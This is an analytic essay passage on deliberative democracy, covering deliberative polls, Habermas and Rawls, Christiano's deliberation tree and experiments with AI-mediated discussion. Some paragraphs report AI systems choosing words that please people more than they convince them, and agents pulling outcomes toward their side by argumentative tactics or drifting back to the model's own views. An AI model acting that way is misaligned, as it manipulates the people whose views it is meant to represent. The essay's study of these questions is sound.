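As the table shows, the parties moved in the same direction on some proposals rather than meeting in the middle. Both became more willing to admit refugees, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further. Both turned against the bond for newborns, with Democrats moving further. The trade agreement counts among the 19 because the average Republican switched from opposing it to supporting it, although the change in the gap was not significant.

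The control group's opinions hardly changed, and on 20 of the 26 proposals the participants' parties converged significantly more than the control group's did. Participants who began at 0 or 10 moved closer together on all 26. Some of this would have happened anyway, because they could not have become more extreme, but on every proposal they converged significantly more than people in the control group who began at the same extremes.

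The parties came significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues had predicted convergence only on highly polarized issues, reasoning that partisans have mostly heard one side of the argument and will adjust once they take the other seriously. Participants also came to like their opponents more. On a "feeling thermometer", Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from about 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats from about 20 to 35.

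### What lasted and what faded

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again over the following year (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). They averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen back to 4.01 ten months later. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fell to 4.34. Relative to the control group, the long-term effect on policy views appeared to vanish. The warmer feelings towards the other party had also largely faded.

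Fishkin and colleagues reply that this does not matter if the purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. Memories fade, and participants had gone home to their usual news sources during a bitter election campaign. This is a reasonable explanation, but the figures would look the same if the weekend had temporarily pushed people away from their settled views. Since nobody observes A*, we cannot tell from the follow-up whether participants were closer to it in September or in July.

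Differences in political behaviour lasted longer. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. Participants were also more likely to follow the campaign, to know which party controlled each house of Congress, and to think their own opinions were worth hearing. Fishkin and colleagues call this a civic awakening and link it to both turnout and choice of candidate. Their results changed little when they used official records of who had voted.

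The size of the effect is much less certain, because the two groups already differed before the weekend. The control group had a higher share of people with no education beyond high school (by 11 percentage points) and of homeowners (by 9 points), and it was slightly more conservative. The researchers adjusted for these and similar differences and showed that the differences stayed stable over time, so dropouts do not explain the gap. But people willing to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may also differ in ways that no questionnaire recorded. The effects the researchers could trace were also small. The leftward shift over the weekend made a vote for Biden about 2 percentage points more likely, while his support differed between the groups by about 15 points.

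### Extreme groups and privileged speakers

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to make groups more extreme. If most members of a group already favour higher pensions, they will hear more arguments for the increase than against it. They will also compare themselves with one another, and those who hesitate may go along with the rest. The political theorist Lynn Sanders objects that some people have an advantage in any public discussion. Well-educated and confident speakers may prevail because of who they are, even when their arguments are no better.

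In a later study, researchers tested both objections on 21 deliberative polls, most of them in the United States and Britain. The data covered 5,736 participants in 372 small groups, who discussed 139 policy issues. Counting each group's discussion of each issue separately gave 2,601 cases. The researchers measured three kinds of change on the scale from 0 to 1:

- Homogenization is the fall in the standard deviation of a group's attitudes, which measures how far apart its members are.
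- Polarization is the movement of the group's average towards whichever end of the scale was nearer at the start.
- Domination is the movement of the group's average in the direction of the view that its advantaged members held at the start. The researchers counted men, people with more education and people with higher incomes as advantaged.

Suppose two well-off people rate a pension rise at 0.4 and two poorer people rate it at 0.8. After the discussion, the poorer two lower their rating to 0.6 and the well-off two keep theirs. The standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so homogenization is 0.1. The average falls from 0.6 to 0.5, away from the nearer end of the scale, so polarization is −0.1. The well-off members started below the average, and the average moved toward their rating, so domination is 0.1.

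| Measure | Average across cases | Share of cases above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination (by gender, education, income or all three) | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

On average, views within a group became slightly more alike and slightly more moderate, and groups were a little more likely to move away from their advantaged members' views than towards them. These effects were small even though the average participant's attitude moved by 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged generally moved slightly further.

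These results count strongly against the claim that deliberation must make groups more extreme or let privileged members prevail. According to Fishkin and Luskin, Sunstein had already acknowledged that data from deliberative polls do not support his "law of group polarization". They attribute this finding to the balanced briefing, the moderators and the confidential questionnaire. Sunstein may still be right about juries and conversations among friends, which lack these features.

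The study is weaker evidence on whether the participants reasoned well. It argues that social pressure would regularly produce all three kinds of change, while seriously weighing the arguments would produce each about half the time. The second prediction assumes that everyday life makes people's opinions too extreme about as often as it makes them too moderate. Social pressure may also have pushed groups towards the extremes while good arguments pulled them back, leaving an average shift near zero.

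The measures also don't show why anyone moved. The two poorer people in the example may have learned that the pension rise would cost more than they thought, or they may have felt unable to contradict an accountant. Domination is 0.1 in both cases. The discussion helped them if their full-consideration attitudes were 0.6 and misled them if those attitudes were 0.8.

Evidence about who speaks is less reassuring. O'Flynn and Sood report that in two online polls many participants hardly spoke, and those who knew more about politics spoke far more than the rest. Women and less educated people spoke less, although the difference disappeared once researchers adjusted for prior knowledge and some other characteristics. That adjustment does not fully answer Sanders, since people with less schooling may stay quiet because they know less about politics, in which case their disadvantage still keeps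 them quiet.

### How far a sample can speak for the public

A small sample can misrepresent the public even before anyone deliberates. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, found that the median citizens' forum in an international database has 40 members. If 60% of a population supports a policy, about 95% of random samples of 40 people will show support between 45% and 75%. For samples of 523, the size of America in One Room, the range is about 56% to 64%. Sampling error is therefore a much weaker objection to large deliberative polls than to most citizens' assemblies.

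Another problem is that people's final opinions are no longer independent once they have talked to one another, and a larger sample does not solve this. One persuasive accountant may change a dozen minds, and if the groups had been assigned differently, the accountant would have talked to other people. Spada and Peixoto conclude that the best way to estimate what a whole population would decide is to run several separate forums and average the results. America in One Room had about 40 small groups, which should even out the effect of any one persuasive participant. But all the groups used the same briefing and heard the same experts, so a mistake in the briefing or by an expert could have affected every group.

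Many people invited to deliberative forums do not take part. In the database that Spada and Peixoto used, the median acceptance rate was 4%, though the database covers many kinds of forum, including some that meet for months. O'Flynn and Sood found that about 75% of those invited to 14 deliberative polls stayed away. Attendance ranged from nearly 92% in a Chinese township to 4.1% in an Argentine city. In a Greek poll, the share of women was 23% lower among participants than in the sample the organizers first interviewed.

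Fishkin and Luskin compared people who attended with those who did not and found few significant differences, most of them modest. Participants were somewhat older, better educated and more knowledgeable. Being able to make such comparisons is a strength of the method, and it is possible because the first survey includes people who later stay at home. But the comparisons can detect only differences that the survey asked about. If people who hate arguing stay away, and would have reached different conclusions, a larger sample will not correct the result.

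### Whether the briefing or the discussion does the work

Fishkin and colleagues say that when researchers have tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that reading the briefing can't replace the weekend of discussion. Yet O'Flynn and Sood report that roughly two-thirds of the learning about publicly available facts happens before the small groups meet.

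These findings are compatible if people can learn facts without reconsidering their opinions. In the Danish poll on the euro, the organizers also surveyed participants as they arrived, and found that in the preceding weeks supporters and opponents had each mostly learned facts that favoured their own side. During the weekend, each side learned facts it had avoided. This suggests that discussion matters partly because it exposes people to information they would not choose for themselves, but the evidence comes from a single poll. Fishkin and Luskin said in 2005 that they had only begun to investigate how much the moderators, the mix of participants and the briefing each contribute.

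Whether deliberation requires other people matters for Christiano's deliberation tree, where the person can read a balanced briefing but interacts only with copies of herself. Fishkin and Luskin accepted that a person might in theory deliberate alone, perhaps with new technology in place of other people (AI agents that speak for absent participants would be one candidate). But they knew of no way to make deliberation significantly informed, balanced and comprehensive without conversation between people.

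### Preferences that line up along one dimension

Even if deliberation does not lead people to agree, it may make their disagreement more orderly. As an example of disorderly disagreement, suppose three citizens rank low, medium and high pensions from best to worst. Ana ranks them low, medium, high. Ben ranks them medium, high, low, and Carla ranks them high, low, medium. By two votes to one, low beats medium, medium beats high, and high beats low, so whichever level the group chooses, a majority would prefer another.

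This is a majority cycle, and it cannot arise among three voters if their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if we can place the options along a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. With the pensions in order of size, Ana and Ben fit this pattern, but Carla doesn't because she ranks the middle option last. If she came to prefer medium to low, all three would fit. Medium would then beat both alternatives, although the three would still have different favourites.

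Researchers measure how close a sample comes to this pattern by finding the largest group of people whose preferences are single-peaked along the same line, and dividing its size by the size of the sample. In the example, the figure rises from two-thirds to one. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) found that preferences in deliberative polls did move closer to being single-peaked. The shift was larger on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Greater agreement about what to do did not fully explain it.

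This is a more modest achievement than consensus, and it makes the meaning of a majority vote clearer. The usual explanation for it is more doubtful. It holds that deliberation leads people to agree on what the issue is about, such as the size of pensions, even if they want different sizes. Rafiee Rad and Roy, in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, argue, partly from computer simulations, that this explanation needs qualifying. Other critics say that agreeing on a single dimension is very demanding and leaves little room for pluralism. Carla, for example, may have a good reason for her ranking if she thinks that a high pension gives people security and a low one at least encourages them to save, while a medium one does neither. If the group persuaded her to treat the issue as purely one of size, it would avoid the cycle, but the vote would no longer reflect her reason.

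### From one weekend to a deliberative society

In *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*, Fishkin (2025) brings together results from 150 applications of his method and argues for using it far more widely. According to Political Science Now's *Theme Panel*, the book's central claim is that deliberation could reduce extreme partisanship and the manipulation of public opinion if it were frequent and widespread enough. *Review of Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?* (2025) calls the book a toolbox because it also covers experiments in schools, companies and reviews of ballot proposals. The emphasis on frequency makes sense because the follow-up to America in One Room found that most changes in policy views had faded within ten months.

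The political philosopher Cristina Lafont, who took part in a 2026 symposium on the book with Fishkin, Mansbridge and colleagues, has questioned whether deliberating samples represent the public. In Spada and Peixoto's account of her earlier argument, participants who have changed their minds no longer hold the views of the population they came from. Fishkin replies that he never meant to represent the public's existing opinions, only those it would hold after deliberating. This answers the objection to the poll as a measurement, but leaves open whether its result should bind people who did not take part.

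Fishkin's team at Stanford has built an online platform with an automated moderator so that more people can take part. Fishkin and colleagues report that it has handled up to 1,000 participants in 104 groups. In *Can We Deliberate, Please?*, the journalist James Traub describes watching one group during a later, online version of America in One Room. The organizers had contacted 30,000 people to find a sample, but the dozen or so in the group he watched were mostly old and white, and several stayed silent. He could not tell how many had read the briefing.

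The group talked about voting reform for six hours, and one participant mistook the software for a member of Fishkin's staff. Nobody was persuaded when they discussed voter fraud, but they all kept their tempers. In the full sample, the share of Republicans satisfied with American democracy rose from 19% to 50%. Traub calls this good news for democracy, and it may be. But satisfaction with democracy is not a policy that people can weigh arguments for and against, and a pleasant weekend with courteous strangers could raise it without bringing anyone closer to a considered view.

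## Agreement among copies and agreement among different people

The group that Traub watched was mostly old and white, which is a defect in a deliberative poll because Fishkin wants a sample to contain the same differences as the public. Habermas also needs participants who differ, since the people affected by a norm know best what it would do to them. Rawls does not need different participants. His parties have the same information and reason in the same way, so one of them could choose for all. Christiano's deliberation tree may contain a billion nodes, but each is a copy of the same person.

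Rawls's parties are alike because he takes away everything that distinguishes one from another, whereas the copies of a woman are alike because they all keep everything that distinguishes her from other people. The copies might therefore all agree to raise pensions because they are thinking of the same elderly mother, while none of Rawls's parties could do so for the sake of a relative.

### Reasoning alone

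Habermas thought Kant and Rawls both let one person do what only a discussion can do. Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws, and anyone can apply this test alone. Habermas argues that Kant could accept this because he assumed each of us can imagine ourselves in everyone else's situation. That assumption is fairly safe where people live and think alike, but in a society with many religions and ways of life, each person has to test a norm against their own understanding of themselves and the world. Rubio Carracedo, in *«Posición original» y «acción comunicativa»*, examines an early passage in which Habermas accused Rawls of repeating Kant's monologue, and finds the charge partly accurate and partly exaggerated.

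Habermas returned to the criticism in 1995, when *The Journal of Philosophy* published his remarks on *Political Liberalism* with a reply from Rawls. In a passage that the philosopher Adrian Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Habermas describes a moral point of view in which everyone takes the perspective of everyone else. A "we-perspective" emerges from these interlocking perspectives, and people can use it to test a disputed norm together. Rawls's parties have no differing perspectives to combine, because the veil of ignorance gives them a single perspective from the start.

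*Procedure in Substance and Substance in Procedure* (Gledhill, 2011) cites an interview in which Habermas said that once Rawls derives particular principles for distributing goods, he is "speaking as a citizen of the United States". A person who reasons alone may mistake his own country's assumptions for results of the procedure, and nobody is there to point this out.

Rawls spent most of his reply to Habermas defending his own theory. *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice* (Kędziora, 2019) identifies only two remarks in it about how the theories differ. The first is that Habermas offers a general philosophy, with its own account of truth and meaning, while Rawls confines himself to politics. The second is that they use different devices to represent the moral point of view. Rawls denied that his device was a monologue in any damaging sense. He argued that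 actual citizens, rather than the parties, make the final judgment on the original position and its principles. They do so in a discussion open to all of them, which he called an "omnilogue", where philosophers have no special authority.

This is a good answer to the charge that one person settles what justice is, but the discussion comes late. Citizens join in after someone else has listed the primary goods and the conceptions of justice to compare, so they can object to either list but don't write the first draft.

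Rawls also argued that every procedure depends on substantive principles, and that Habermas relies on them too when he trusts public discussion only under ideal conditions. Gledhill agrees, but thinks Rawls missed what Habermas meant by a procedure. Habermas meant a practice of argument whose participants can question its assumptions. Citizens can question the assumptions of the original position, but the parties inside it cannot.

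### Whether the comparison is a fair one

James Gordon Finlayson thinks that many commentators on the exchange between Habermas and Rawls have compared the wrong things. Habermas's principle (U) tests whether everyone concerned could accept a norm's effects, and it applies to moral norms about how people treat one another. The parties in Rawls's original position choose principles for a society's main institutions, whose rules the state can enforce. In *Where the Right Gets in* (2016), Finlayson argues that neither (U) nor the original position is relevant to the real dispute, which is about what makes democratic law legitimate.

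In a review of Finlayson's *The Habermas-Rawls Debate*, Hinsch adds that Rawls used the original position to set out his premises clearly, not to describe how people deal with one another. On this reading, it does not matter that the parties never talk, because they are a way of presenting an argument for readers to discuss.

Kędziora disagrees with Finlayson and concludes that Habermas was right to read Rawls's theory as a moral one. Rawls starts from principles of justice, uses them to design a constitution, and then judges particular laws by that constitution. The principles therefore stand above the law and guide it, much as moral norms would. Habermas denies that legitimate law derives from morality in this way.

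Finlayson is probably right about what divided Habermas and Rawls most deeply. But even if they were mainly arguing about something else, whether one person can reason on behalf of many is still a question about both moral norms and institutions. Finlayson's distinction does show that the answer may depend on the task. If a woman uses a deliberation tree to decide whether to change careers, nobody has much reason to complain that she consulted only herself, but people would have more reason to complain if she used one to set their pensions.

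Rawls's own defence does not apply easily to the tree, because Christiano imagined a machine that would act on the tree's answers, and the tree does not set out premises for others to discuss. Any omnilogue would have to take place outside the tree and before the machine acted.

### Other people as the woman imagines them

Seyla Benhabib, who wanted discourse ethics to assume equal respect openly, made a related objection to Rawls in the 1980s. To see a choice from another person's point of view, we need to know something about that person, such as their history, attachments and fears. Behind the veil nobody has any of these, so Benhabib argued that the parties cannot be told apart and there is no "other" whose point of view anyone could take.

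Susan Okin had criticized Rawls's treatment of the family, but she defended the veil of ignorance against this kind of objection. On her reading, someone who might turn out to be anyone has to think from the position of everybody, taking each in turn, rather than as nobody in particular. Okin believed that this requires strong empathy and a readiness to listen to people very different from oneself.

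Okin's reply makes the veil a sensible exercise for real people. But if we have to listen to others to do it well, one person cannot do it alone, and Rawls is closer to Habermas than either of them suggested.

Benhabib's objection does not apply to the nodes in the tree, which keep all their particulars, but it does apply to everyone else, because other people appear only as the template person imagines them. The tree at first seems well suited to Okin's exercise. One node could spend several days thinking as a pensioner, another as a taxpayer, and another as the daughter who is hiding from her father. No real person has time to think from so many positions so carefully.

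But the nodes have only one person's experience. Piper argues that insight into other people's inner lives comes from extensive contact with them, for example from living in another culture or taking a job outside one's own class. Copying a woman a million times gives her far more time to imagine poverty but no more experience of being poor.

Christiano's early definition lets the person talk to friends during the few days, so some outside views can enter the tree. A copy could telephone a friend who had a violent father and learn what the other copies had missed. How much this helps depends on whom the woman knows, and her friends are likely to resemble her.

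### Eleven voters and eleven copies

When several people attempt the same hard question, they can go with the majority answer. If 11 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the chance that six or more are right is about 75%. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the general rule in 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more often than not, a larger group has a more reliable majority.

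Eleven copies who all make the same mistakes are still right 60% of the time when they vote. Actual copies would vary somewhat, because one might notice something that another overlooked, but a little variation does not make their majority vote much more reliable. Suppose a woman would be right 80% of the time on half of the questions she faces and 40% of the time on the other half, so that her average is still 60%. The table compares this case with the other two.

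| Who votes | One voter | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent people, each right 60% of the time | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| Copies that always answer alike | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Copies right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% on the rest | 60% | 62% | 51% |

In the last row, the majority of 101 copies is almost always right on the half of the questions the woman tends to get right and almost always wrong on the other half, so the vote does worse overall than a single copy would.

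Voting among copies is therefore good at removing slips, such as a misread figure, but bad at removing misconceptions. Unanimity among copies is also less informative than unanimity among different people. If a hundred copies of the woman agree that a pension scheme is affordable, we mostly learn what she thinks, while the same agreement among a hundred strangers with different backgrounds is some evidence that the scheme is affordable.

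This limit applies to voting and doesn't settle how useful it is to divide a problem among copies. In Christiano's chess example the nodes never vote, because each answers a different question. A woman who is right 60% of the time about who will win can still be right almost every time about whether a king is in check, and the usefulness of dividing the problem depends on how rarely she is wrong on such small questions.

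Shared error can even be an advantage here. Suppose an answer depends on 20 steps and the woman gets each step right 95% of the time. If her errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is about 36%. If they occur together, because she either understands the subject or does not, the chance may be as high as 95%.

The damage occurs when nodes check one another, since a copy is likely to approve a mistake it would have made itself. It also occurs when nodes decide what to ask. If the woman thinks of supporting one's parents as a matter of money, the top node will divide the question into smaller questions about money. The copies may answer all of these perfectly, but none would add the missing question about safety.

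### Three children and a flute

Percentages like these make sense only if each question has a right answer. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist Amartya Sen describes three children quarrelling over a flute. One is the only child who can play it. Another is so poor that he has no toys. The third has spent months making the flute. Each claim would probably convince us if we heard it alone.

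A utilitarian would tend to favor the child who can play, an egalitarian the poor child and a libertarian the child who made the flute. Sen argues that none of these principles is disguised self-interest. Three adults with no stake in the flute could each reason impartially and still disagree about who should get it. He concludes that Rawls was too confident that impartial parties would settle on one set of principles.

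Rawls could decline to answer this question, as he would the one about dividing a country's income, and ask about the rules of a just society instead. But the same three adults could still disagree about whether those rules should let people keep what they make.

If the template person believes that people own what they produce, her copies could examine the case for every child at length and all favour the maker. To an outsider this would look like consensus, but a tree built from another thoughtful person might favour the poor child just as unanimously. Two trees that disagree about a chess position can't both be right, but if they disagree about the flute, the two people may simply give different weight to need and to work. Running trees from several different people would at least reveal such disagreements, which a single tree might hide.

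A scrupulous template person might answer that fair-minded people disagree about which child should get the flute. That would be honest, but someone would still have to choose one of the children.

### Experiments with AI in group discussion

In several recent experiments, an AI system has done some of what people in a discussion normally do for one another. The best known used the "Habermas Machine", which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024. They divided participants into small groups and asked for written opinions on subjects such as immigration and universal childcare. A language model drafted statements of common ground. The system then predicted how each member would rank the drafts and selected the winner of a simulated vote. Members criticized the winning statement, and the model revised it.

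*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) summarizes the results. The 5,734 participants, all UK residents, preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and fairer. Their views also converged more than in unmediated discussion. But support grew more for majority positions than for minority ones, even though the revised statements mentioned the minority's criticisms.

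Habermas would probably also have objected that the members wrote to the machine and not to one another, so a person could endorse a well-worded statement without having to answer the neighbour it would harm. A system that selects whatever people will rank highest also resembles the reward-based version of Christiano's tree, and carries the same risk of finding words that please people rather than reasons that convince them. Public reluctance is another obstacle. Sharoff describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, although they had not seen any AI output.

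In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to what a node does, thinking alone before anyone else is involved. They recruited Americans online, and 1,173 of them completed a text discussion in 391 groups of three. The topics were federal money for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and police use of live facial recognition. For seven minutes before the discussion, some participants talked to a chatbot that asked neutral questions about what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an irrelevant video.

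The AI model that ran the chatbot also scored each discussion afterwards, on an index based on Habermas's ethics that rewards giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, which means about 62% of them did better than the median video group. Writing alone produced no detectable improvement. It also left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did, though this finding was exploratory.

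Li and colleagues connect this with a theory that human reasoning developed for arguing with others. On that theory, people reasoning alone mostly look for support for what they already believe, and need an opponent to correct them. A tree of copies might then have a serious problem, because every node consults someone who starts on its own side. But seven minutes of writing is very little compared with several days of research, and a node can ask a copy to attack its argument. The chatbot's questions helped even though it too had no opposing opinion.

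The chatbot helped only in the 303 groups with members on both sides of the issue, where its advantage over the video rose to 0.38 standard deviations. In the 88 groups without opposing views, the kind of preparation made no difference, and the discussions were worse overall. These like-minded groups are the nearest thing in the trial to a conversation among copies. But Li and colleagues did not assign people to like-minded groups at random, and more than half of the groups discussing broadcasting were one-sided, so the topic may explain part of the difference. The index also measures how well people argued, not whether they were right.

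In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) let AI agents deliberate in people's place. The study's 746 American participants each divided a budget among four priorities in AI policy, such as limits on government surveillance and rules of consent for using personal data. Everyone tried three processes, on different topics and in random order. In the first, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, an AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy on its own.

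Participants gave these processes average ratings of 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10, and most preferred taking part themselves. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, having an agent closed 68% of the gap between the single system and direct participation. On a measure of fairness, it closed 82%, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Some participants felt well represented, but one wrote that the agent had been "steamrolled".

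These ratings are weaker support for Habermas than they may appear. People who took part themselves talked to four machines, and nobody in the study discussed anything with another human. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare having an agent with a discussion among people, they split evenly. Taking part directly changed people's minds slightly more, moving their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 when an agent stood in for them. If discussion is valuable partly because people reconsider their own views, someone who sends a representative loses some of that value.

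Earlier tests in the same study, with simulated rather than real people, are more worrying. The agents held 1,000 discussions to draft a policy for controlling swarms of AI agents, and they agreed at the earliest possible round in every one. Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets to make conflicts harder to avoid, since a gain for one priority in a budget is a loss for another. They also mention earlier research in which AI agents assigned different political positions drifted back towards the model's own views as they debated. If a copy of a woman plays the part of a taxpayer, it might drift back towards her own opinions in the same way.

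### Copies of different people

If the problem is that every node is the same person, the natural fix is to let nodes consult copies of different people. A node working on pensions could put one question to a copy of a pensioner and another to a copy of an economist, and each of them could consult the others. Christiano's proof that a stable way of answering exists would still work, because the oracle would only need a separate set of answers for each person, and the full list of answers would still be finite.

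Mixing people in this way would make errors more independent, though people who read the same newspapers would still share some. It would also bring in experience that no single template person has. If one adult in 1,000 is hiding from a violent parent, a random sample of 523 people has about a 41% chance of including one, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Organizers can rarely afford to bring 3,000 people together for a weekend, but the tree is imaginary, so its designer can include that many or more.

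The daughter's presence helps only if some node thinks to ask her. A designer could require nodes to send every proposal to everyone, which would come closer to Habermas's rule that anyone may question anything. The nodes would also have to write for people unlike themselves, whereas a woman can write to her own copy in shorthand. Sharoff reports on a project to make official language easier to understand for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. In a selection of European Parliament and United Nations documents, between 92% and 96% of the sentences needed simplifying. In a tree without follow-up messages, a person who misread the question could not ask what it meant.

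Participants in a mixed tree would also lack the shared aims that keep copies of one woman honest with each other. A copy of a rich taxpayer might exaggerate the cost of pensions. Even without lying, participants could gain influence by how they argue. In 5,947 simulated budget discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents pulled the result closer to the wishes of the people they represented when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Eighty percent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about the risk that someone might manipulate such a system.

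Someone still has to write the final answer, and if the top node is a copy of the pensioner, the tree defines what one well-advised pensioner would conclude. For Habermas, however, agreement depends on a "yes" or "no" from each individual, which nobody else can give on their behalf. A designer could give every person in the tree a veto, but then the question about the flute might never be answered. Piper raises this difficulty against Habermas, arguing that people can merge their perspectives into one only if those perspectives are reconcilable to begin with.

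A majority vote would always produce an answer, and so would a rule that gives more weight to those with the most at stake. But the result would no longer be one person's enlightened judgment, which is what Christiano set out to define. It would depend on whom the designer included and how their answers were combined, and a libertarian and an egalitarian may disagree about those choices for the same reasons they disagree about the flute.

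## What the deliberators are allowed to know

A designer who has decided whom to include in a deliberation tree must also decide what they may know. Rawls has his parties choose without knowing anything about themselves. Fishkin lets participants keep what they know and adds a balanced briefing and experts who disagree. Habermas admits any argument from anyone and excludes only force and deception. In Christiano's tree, a node has all the template person's memories, but it learns about the problem mainly from its question and from the replies it requests. (In the early definition it can also read, run experiments and telephone friends.)

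Copies in the tree therefore already lack a good deal of information. A copy who has to find out what pensioners pay in rent may not know whether her answer will help raise pensions or cut them. But she knows exactly who she is, which is the knowledge Rawls most wanted to remove.

### A veil for a wealthy template person

Suppose the template person owns a chain of hotels, and the root question is which of the three economies in the discussion of Rawls is most just. Economy A gives three groups of equal size incomes of 2, 10 and 30, B gives them 8, 10 and 12, and C gives them 6, 12 and 21. She expects to be in the best-off group whichever economy she picks.

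The designer could hide who is asking, so that no node can tell whether the question came from a pensioners' union or an employers' association. This would help if the nodes tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. But it would not hide the woman's own interests from them, because every copy remembers owning the hotels.

The designer could instruct each node to ignore its own position. The wealthy node may sincerely follow this instruction and stop thinking of the 30 as hers, but her wealth has affected what she believes. Most of the people she has heard discuss taxes own businesses, so she expects many firms to close under B. She has never lived on 6, and imagines that life as modest but comfortable. Both beliefs make C look better than B, and neither feels like self-interest, so she does not think to set them aside. Neuman (2026) makes the general point in *Justice After Identity*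 that a wealthy person reasoning behind a veil still has a lifetime of experience as one.

She might also overcorrect and choose B only because she distrusts her preference for C. To correct by the right amount, she would have to know what she would have thought without the money, which is what she is trying to find out.

Real ignorance would require copies who do not know that they are rich. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) calls decision making behind a veil "a purely imaginary condition", but the tree is imaginary too, so a designer could stipulate that the copies have lost the relevant memories. It is hard to decide which memories those are. A copy who forgets her bank balance but remembers her staff can guess that she is rich, but if she forgets everything connected with her money, she also loses what she knows about how businesses respond to taxes. Rawls could give his parties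 general facts about economics, whereas a real person learned them through her own experience. The more the designer removes, the harder it is to call the result this woman's enlightened judgment.

Facts about the problem are easier to hide than facts about the person. The top node could describe the three economies without saying who is in each group. Neuman suggests a similar approach for testing language models, with invented peoples called the Orins, Belans and Taves, so that the models cannot rely on their associations with familiar groups. A copy comparing the Orins' 6 with the Taves' 21 has less opportunity to favour hotel owners. But she also can't consider that the Orins are too old to work. The top node still knows who is in each group and decides what to do with her reply.

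Some questions can't be answered without the facts that a veil hides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Mills argued that assessing a racist society requires a theory that takes account of its history of injustice and calls for compensating the victims. Rawls would use principles chosen behind the veil to identify the injustice, and a separate theory to determine how to repair it. A tree could divide the work similarly. One node could compare principles for an unnamed society, and another, with all the records, could work out what a particular country owes to families it once barred from owning land.

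### Experiments on people

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reported experiments in which students really did not know one fact about themselves, the income they would receive. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each of 34 groups of five students tried to agree unanimously on a rule for distributing income. The rules on offer were to maximize the lowest income, the average income, the average income with a guaranteed minimum, or the average income with a limit on the gap between rich and poor. A random draw then put each student in one of five income classes, and the experimenters paid them accordingly.

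Twenty-three groups chose to maximize average income with a floor. Only one group chose to maximize the lowest income, which is the closest of the four rules to Rawls's difference principle. Most groups would have ended up with economy C rather than B if they had set the floor at 5.

This is evidence against Rawls's prediction, but it is not strong. The students were choosing a payment for an experiment, so they did not have to ask whether they could bear the result for life. They also knew their own politics and attitudes to risk, which may be why seven groups failed to agree, although Rawls expected any argument that convinced one party to convince them all. Every group chose in ignorance, so the result does not show what difference the ignorance made. Researchers in Poland repeated the early experiments, so the evidence at least comes from more than one country.

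*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) asked people to imagine ignorance instead. One dilemma was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six people, and said what they would want purely out of self-interest. Pushing gives them a 5 in 6 chance of living, and not pushing gives them 1 in 6. They then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, and were more likely to approve of pushing than people who had not done the exercise. The exercise had similar effects on responses to a medical dilemma, a real donation to charity and a policy for self-driving cars.

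*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes how the earlier study tested whether thinking about odds has this effect even when the odds are not impartial. The 735 participants considered a self-driving car that had to kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. Some imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, which gave them an equal chance of being each person, and others imagined a 9 in 10 chance. Those with equal chances were more likely to approve afterwards of saving the nine.

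The 2021 paper applied the method to a shortage of ventilators. A doctor has one left and must choose between a 65-year-old who arrived first and a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Either patient would live to 80 if saved. The table shows the larger of the two studies, with 1,256 participants. The middle columns give the share who judged it acceptable to save the younger patient, and the last column gives the share who wanted this for themselves when they imagined having a 50% chance of being each patient.

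| Age of participant | Judged it acceptable, no exercise | Judged it acceptable, after the exercise | Wanted it for themselves, during the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% | 83% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% | 75% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% | 62% |

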